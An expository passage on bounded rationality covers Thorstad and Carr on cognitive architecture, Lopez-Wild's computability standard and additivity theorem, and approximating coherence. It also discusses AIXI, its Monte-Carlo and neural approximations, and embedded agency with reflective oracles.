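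Thorstad uses a distinction from cognitive science to separate the limits that matter to what an agent ought to do from those that don't. A mind's architecture consists of the features that stay constant over time and across tasks, such as the capacity of working memory but not its current contents. An agent can't change its architecture at the moment of choice, so a theory of what it ought to do should hold the architecture fixed. The theory shouldn't hold overoptimism fixed, because the same architecture could have produced a better judgement.

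Thorstad argues that this distinction sorts Carr's examples correctly, though he treats implicit bias as a complicated case. He is not sure he can draw it precisely. He compares it to the distinction between culpable and non-culpable ignorance, which most philosophers accept without agreeing on its exact boundary.

What counts as architecture is easier to settle for Russell and Subramanian's agents, where the machine is fixed and the designer chooses the program, than for people. Carr describes patients with somatoparaphrenia, the delusion that one of their own limbs belongs to someone else. If the cause is a lasting brain injury, it may be part of the patient's architecture, and Thorstad's rule would then excuse a belief that Carr considers clearly irrational. Thorstad could reply that the injury isn't architectural because it affects only one subject, but he would then have to say how general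 a feature must be to count as architectural.

Thorstad also disagrees with Carr's view that a complete theory of limited reasoning must include a theory of the ideal. Thorstad distinguishes a perfect state from a standard that directly ranks an agent's options. For the agent with the 128-bit seed, the logarithmic score is such a standard. It ranks a forecast of 1/2 above a confident guess without reference to an unlimited agent.

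### Computability as a middle standard

Lopez-Wild objects that Carr's norms count a careful planner and someone who relies on horoscopes as equally irrational, and that on Thorstad's view what an agent should believe always depends on the agent's abilities. Lopez-Wild proposes that an agent's credences should be computable by a Turing machine, with no limit on time or memory. This standard is the same for everyone. It also respects a version of "ought implies can", because no real agent can do what no Turing machine can do.

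His main theorem concerns additivity. Every coherent agent's credence in "A or B" is the sum of its credences in A and B if the two can't both be true. Countable additivity extends this rule to infinite lists of alternatives. The statistician Bruno de Finetti required additivity only for finite lists, because the extension rules out a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. Every number in such a lottery has the same probability, so the total is infinite if that probability is positive and zero if it is zero, but the total has to be 1 because some number is certain to win.

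Lopez-Wild's theorem states that no computable credence function can be additive for finite lists but not for infinite ones, provided a countable collection of events generates all the others. Suppose a program receives an event as an endless list of facts about which numbers it includes, and must estimate the event's probability to within 1/4 after reading finitely many of them. The fair lottery defeats it:

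1. Give the program the event that includes every number. Its probability is 1, so the program must eventually answer at least 3/4. Suppose it has by then read that the numbers 1 to m are included.
2. Now give it the event that includes only the numbers 1 to m, whose probability in the fair lottery is zero.
3. The program reads the same m facts and gives the same answer, which is now wrong.

A countably additive lottery avoids this problem. If the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a program that has read that the first ten are in a set can calculate that the set's probability is at least 1,023/1,024.

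The argument depends on how the program receives the event. Suppose the only events are finite sets of numbers and sets that leave out finitely many numbers. Each has a short description, such as "only 3 and 8" or "everything except 3 and 8". A program can compute the fair lottery for these events by answering 0 to the first kind of description and 1 to the second. Lopez-Wild's formal coding also lists facts of the form "the event includes everything except these numbers", so a program could wait for one of them before answering. His proof seems to need a coding that reveals events one number at a time.

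Even if the theorem holds in full, the standard does little to help a limited agent answer the questions it faces. A Turing machine can search all 2^128 seeds because there are finitely many, so the coherent answer is computable.

| Standard | Probability of the actual next bit, 20-bit seed | Probability of the actual next bit, 128-bit seed |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |
| Computable, with any amount of time | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |
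| At most a billion trials | nearly 1 | about 1/2 |

Some ideal demands are impossible for any program to meet. If the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, no program can give every provable sentence a credence of 1 and every disprovable one a credence of 0, as coherence requires. Such a program would separate the provable sentences from the disprovable ones, which logicians have proved impossible. By Lopez-Wild's principle, no real agent has a duty to be coherent about all of arithmetic. He also reports that conditionalization is not always computable and asks what rule should replace it. His standard can show that a norm demands too much of every agent, but a computable norm may still require far more steps than a particular agent can carry out.

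### Whether closer to the ideal is better

A limited agent that can't be coherent might still try to be as close to coherent as possible. Whether this helps depends on the measure of closeness.

Suppose an agent multiplies four-digit numbers in its head and knows that it gets 90% of the answers right, so it has a credence of 0.9 in each answer. An ideal agent would make no mistakes and would be certain of every answer. If the limited agent became certain too but made just as many mistakes, its credences would be less accurate, because its uncertainty would no longer compensate for its mistakes. Its average squared error would rise from 0.09 to 0.10, and its average logarithmic loss would rise from 0.47 bits to infinity.

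In this example, the agent satisfies more of the ideal rules but ends up further from the ideal credences on average. Carr's view allows a more radical conflict, in which the best norms for limited people prohibit credences that are closer to the ideal. She interprets the reaction to Fictional Lagrange as a conflict of this kind.

Staffel's *Unsettled Thoughts* (2018) gives the main defence of approximating ideal rationality, arguing that less irrational credences are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. According to Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Staffel's central argument is that an agent with incoherent credences can always move them towards coherence in some way that is guaranteed to make them more accurate and to reduce how much the agent can be made to lose on bets. Konek thinks the argument needs a small adjustment.

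Suppose a theory T implies a claim C, but an agent has a credence of 0.9 in T and 0.2 in C. Coherence requires its credence in C to be at least as high as its credence in T. The table gives the total squared error of several possible credences in the three cases that logic allows.

| Credence in T, credence in C | T and C true | Only C true | Both false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2 (the agent's own) | 0.65 | 1.45 | 0.85 |
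| 0.725, 0.375 (halfway to the nearest coherent pair) | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 0.55, 0.55 (the nearest coherent pair) | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 0.9, 0.9 (only C changed) | 0.02 | 0.82 | 1.62 |
| 0.2, 0.2 (only T changed) | 1.28 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

Moving straight towards the nearest coherent pair of credences reduces the agent's error in every case, even if the agent goes only halfway. Changing only one credence also makes the agent coherent, but can nearly double its error. An agent that keeps believing a false theory and adjusts its other credences to fit becomes coherent but less accurate. Reducing incoherence therefore improves accuracy only when the agent changes its credences in certain directions.

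The agent also has to know that T implies C before it can find the right direction. For a pseudorandom bit, moving from 1/2 towards coherence means moving towards the correct answer. This would improve the agent's accuracy, but the agent can't do this on purpose without finding the seed.

In *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals*, Daoust raises a different difficulty. We can measure how far an agent is from its ideal counterpart only if we can imagine an ideal agent with the same evidence. Suppose a person reads about an experiment in which most participants wrongly judged "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" to be more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". She realises that she made the same mistake, becomes less confident in her own reasoning about probability and starts to consult experts. Her response is sensible, and it depends on knowing that she is not ideally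 rational. An ideal agent cannot know this about itself, because it would be false, so she has no ideal counterpart with the same knowledge.

One could limit the comparison to norms that don't depend on evidence, such as coherence. Daoust objects that this leaves out most Bayesian norms, including conditionalization. An incoherent agent needs some rule for learning, but conditionalization is defined only for coherent starting credences. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel 2021) extends a standard betting argument for conditionalization to find a property that updating plans should have whether or not the agent starts out coherent.

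### What AIXI is good for

AIXI could serve as a definition of intelligence, an upper bound on performance, or a design to approximate. As a definition, it specifies exactly what doing as well as possible across all computable environments means, given a prior and a horizon.

AIXI gives an exact upper bound on expected reward under its own prior, but the bound is often uninformative. An agent can fall far below it because of a bad program or too little computing time, and the bound doesn't show which. A forecaster that reports 1/2 for every pseudorandom bit falls short only because it has too little time.

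Researchers have also treated AIXI as a design to approximate. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) replaces AIXI's two infeasible parts. Its agent simulates a sample of futures instead of examining every possible one, and it simulates actions more often if they have looked promising. It also replaces the set of all programs with context trees, which predict the next bit from the last few. A very simple tree might learn that the next bit usually differs from the last one.

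There are 458,330 such trees that look back at most five bits. A method called context tree weighting averages over all of them exactly, giving simpler trees more weight, and updates only six nodes for each new bit. Without being told the rules, the agent learned to do well in several small domains, including noughts and crosses and a three-card version of poker. It also learned to play a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze, but it played far from perfectly.

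Most of the reduction in computation comes from using a narrower prior. If a pattern depends on something further back than the trees cover, the agent gives the correct model a prior of zero and can never learn it. The agent therefore lacks the universality that made AIXI an ideal, even though its equation has the same form.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, kept a much broader range of patterns and used neural networks to find the shortcuts. They generated random programs, ran each for a limited time and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. A network with the lowest possible average logarithmic loss on this data would reproduce the probabilities of the process that generated it. Those probabilities form a time-limited variant of the universal prior. Larger networks generally predicted better, and training on program outputs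 also improved predictions of other kinds of sequence.

The training takes a lot of computation, but each prediction afterwards takes a fixed and fairly small amount, so a trained network can't search 2^128 seeds either. The goal of this kind of training is the best predictor a network of a given size can implement, which may differ greatly from the universal prior however good the training is.

### An agent outside its own world

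Both approximations, like AIXI, treat the agent as separate from the environment with which it exchanges actions and percepts. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that this leaves out much of what a real agent has to deal with. A robot is part of the world it reasons about. It is made of the same material as everything else, the world can damage or change it, and it is smaller than the world it has to model.

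AIXI cannot accurately represent a world that contains AIXI, because its hypotheses are all computable environments and AIXI itself is incomputable. An agent with a time limit has a similar problem. If it uses all its steps to choose an action, it has none left to simulate a world in which it makes that choice, unless it finds a shortcut. The problem is worse when there are other agents, because a good model of an opponent may have to include the opponent's model of the agent.

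AIXI predicts its percepts but treats its own actions as free choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent that also predicts its own actions, so it is uncertain about itself in the same way it is about the rest of the world. It can treat an action it is considering as evidence about what similar agents will do. This lets two such agents cooperate where agents that regard their choices as unrelated would not. In the universal version, agents that start from a Solomonoff-style prior can form consistent predictions of one another.

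For this they need more than ordinary computation, so the construction relies on reflective oracles, the hypothetical devices that AIQI also uses. A program could ask an oracle whether the program itself will probably print a 1, and then do the opposite, which would make any definite answer wrong. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, so that the program prints a 1 exactly half the time and neither answer counts as wrong.

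An algorithm can approach a reflective oracle in the limit, but no program can compute all the oracle's answers. The theory therefore models ideal agents consistently as part of their own world but does not account for the time they spend thinking. An agent that must act within a thousand steps still needs another way to predict itself.
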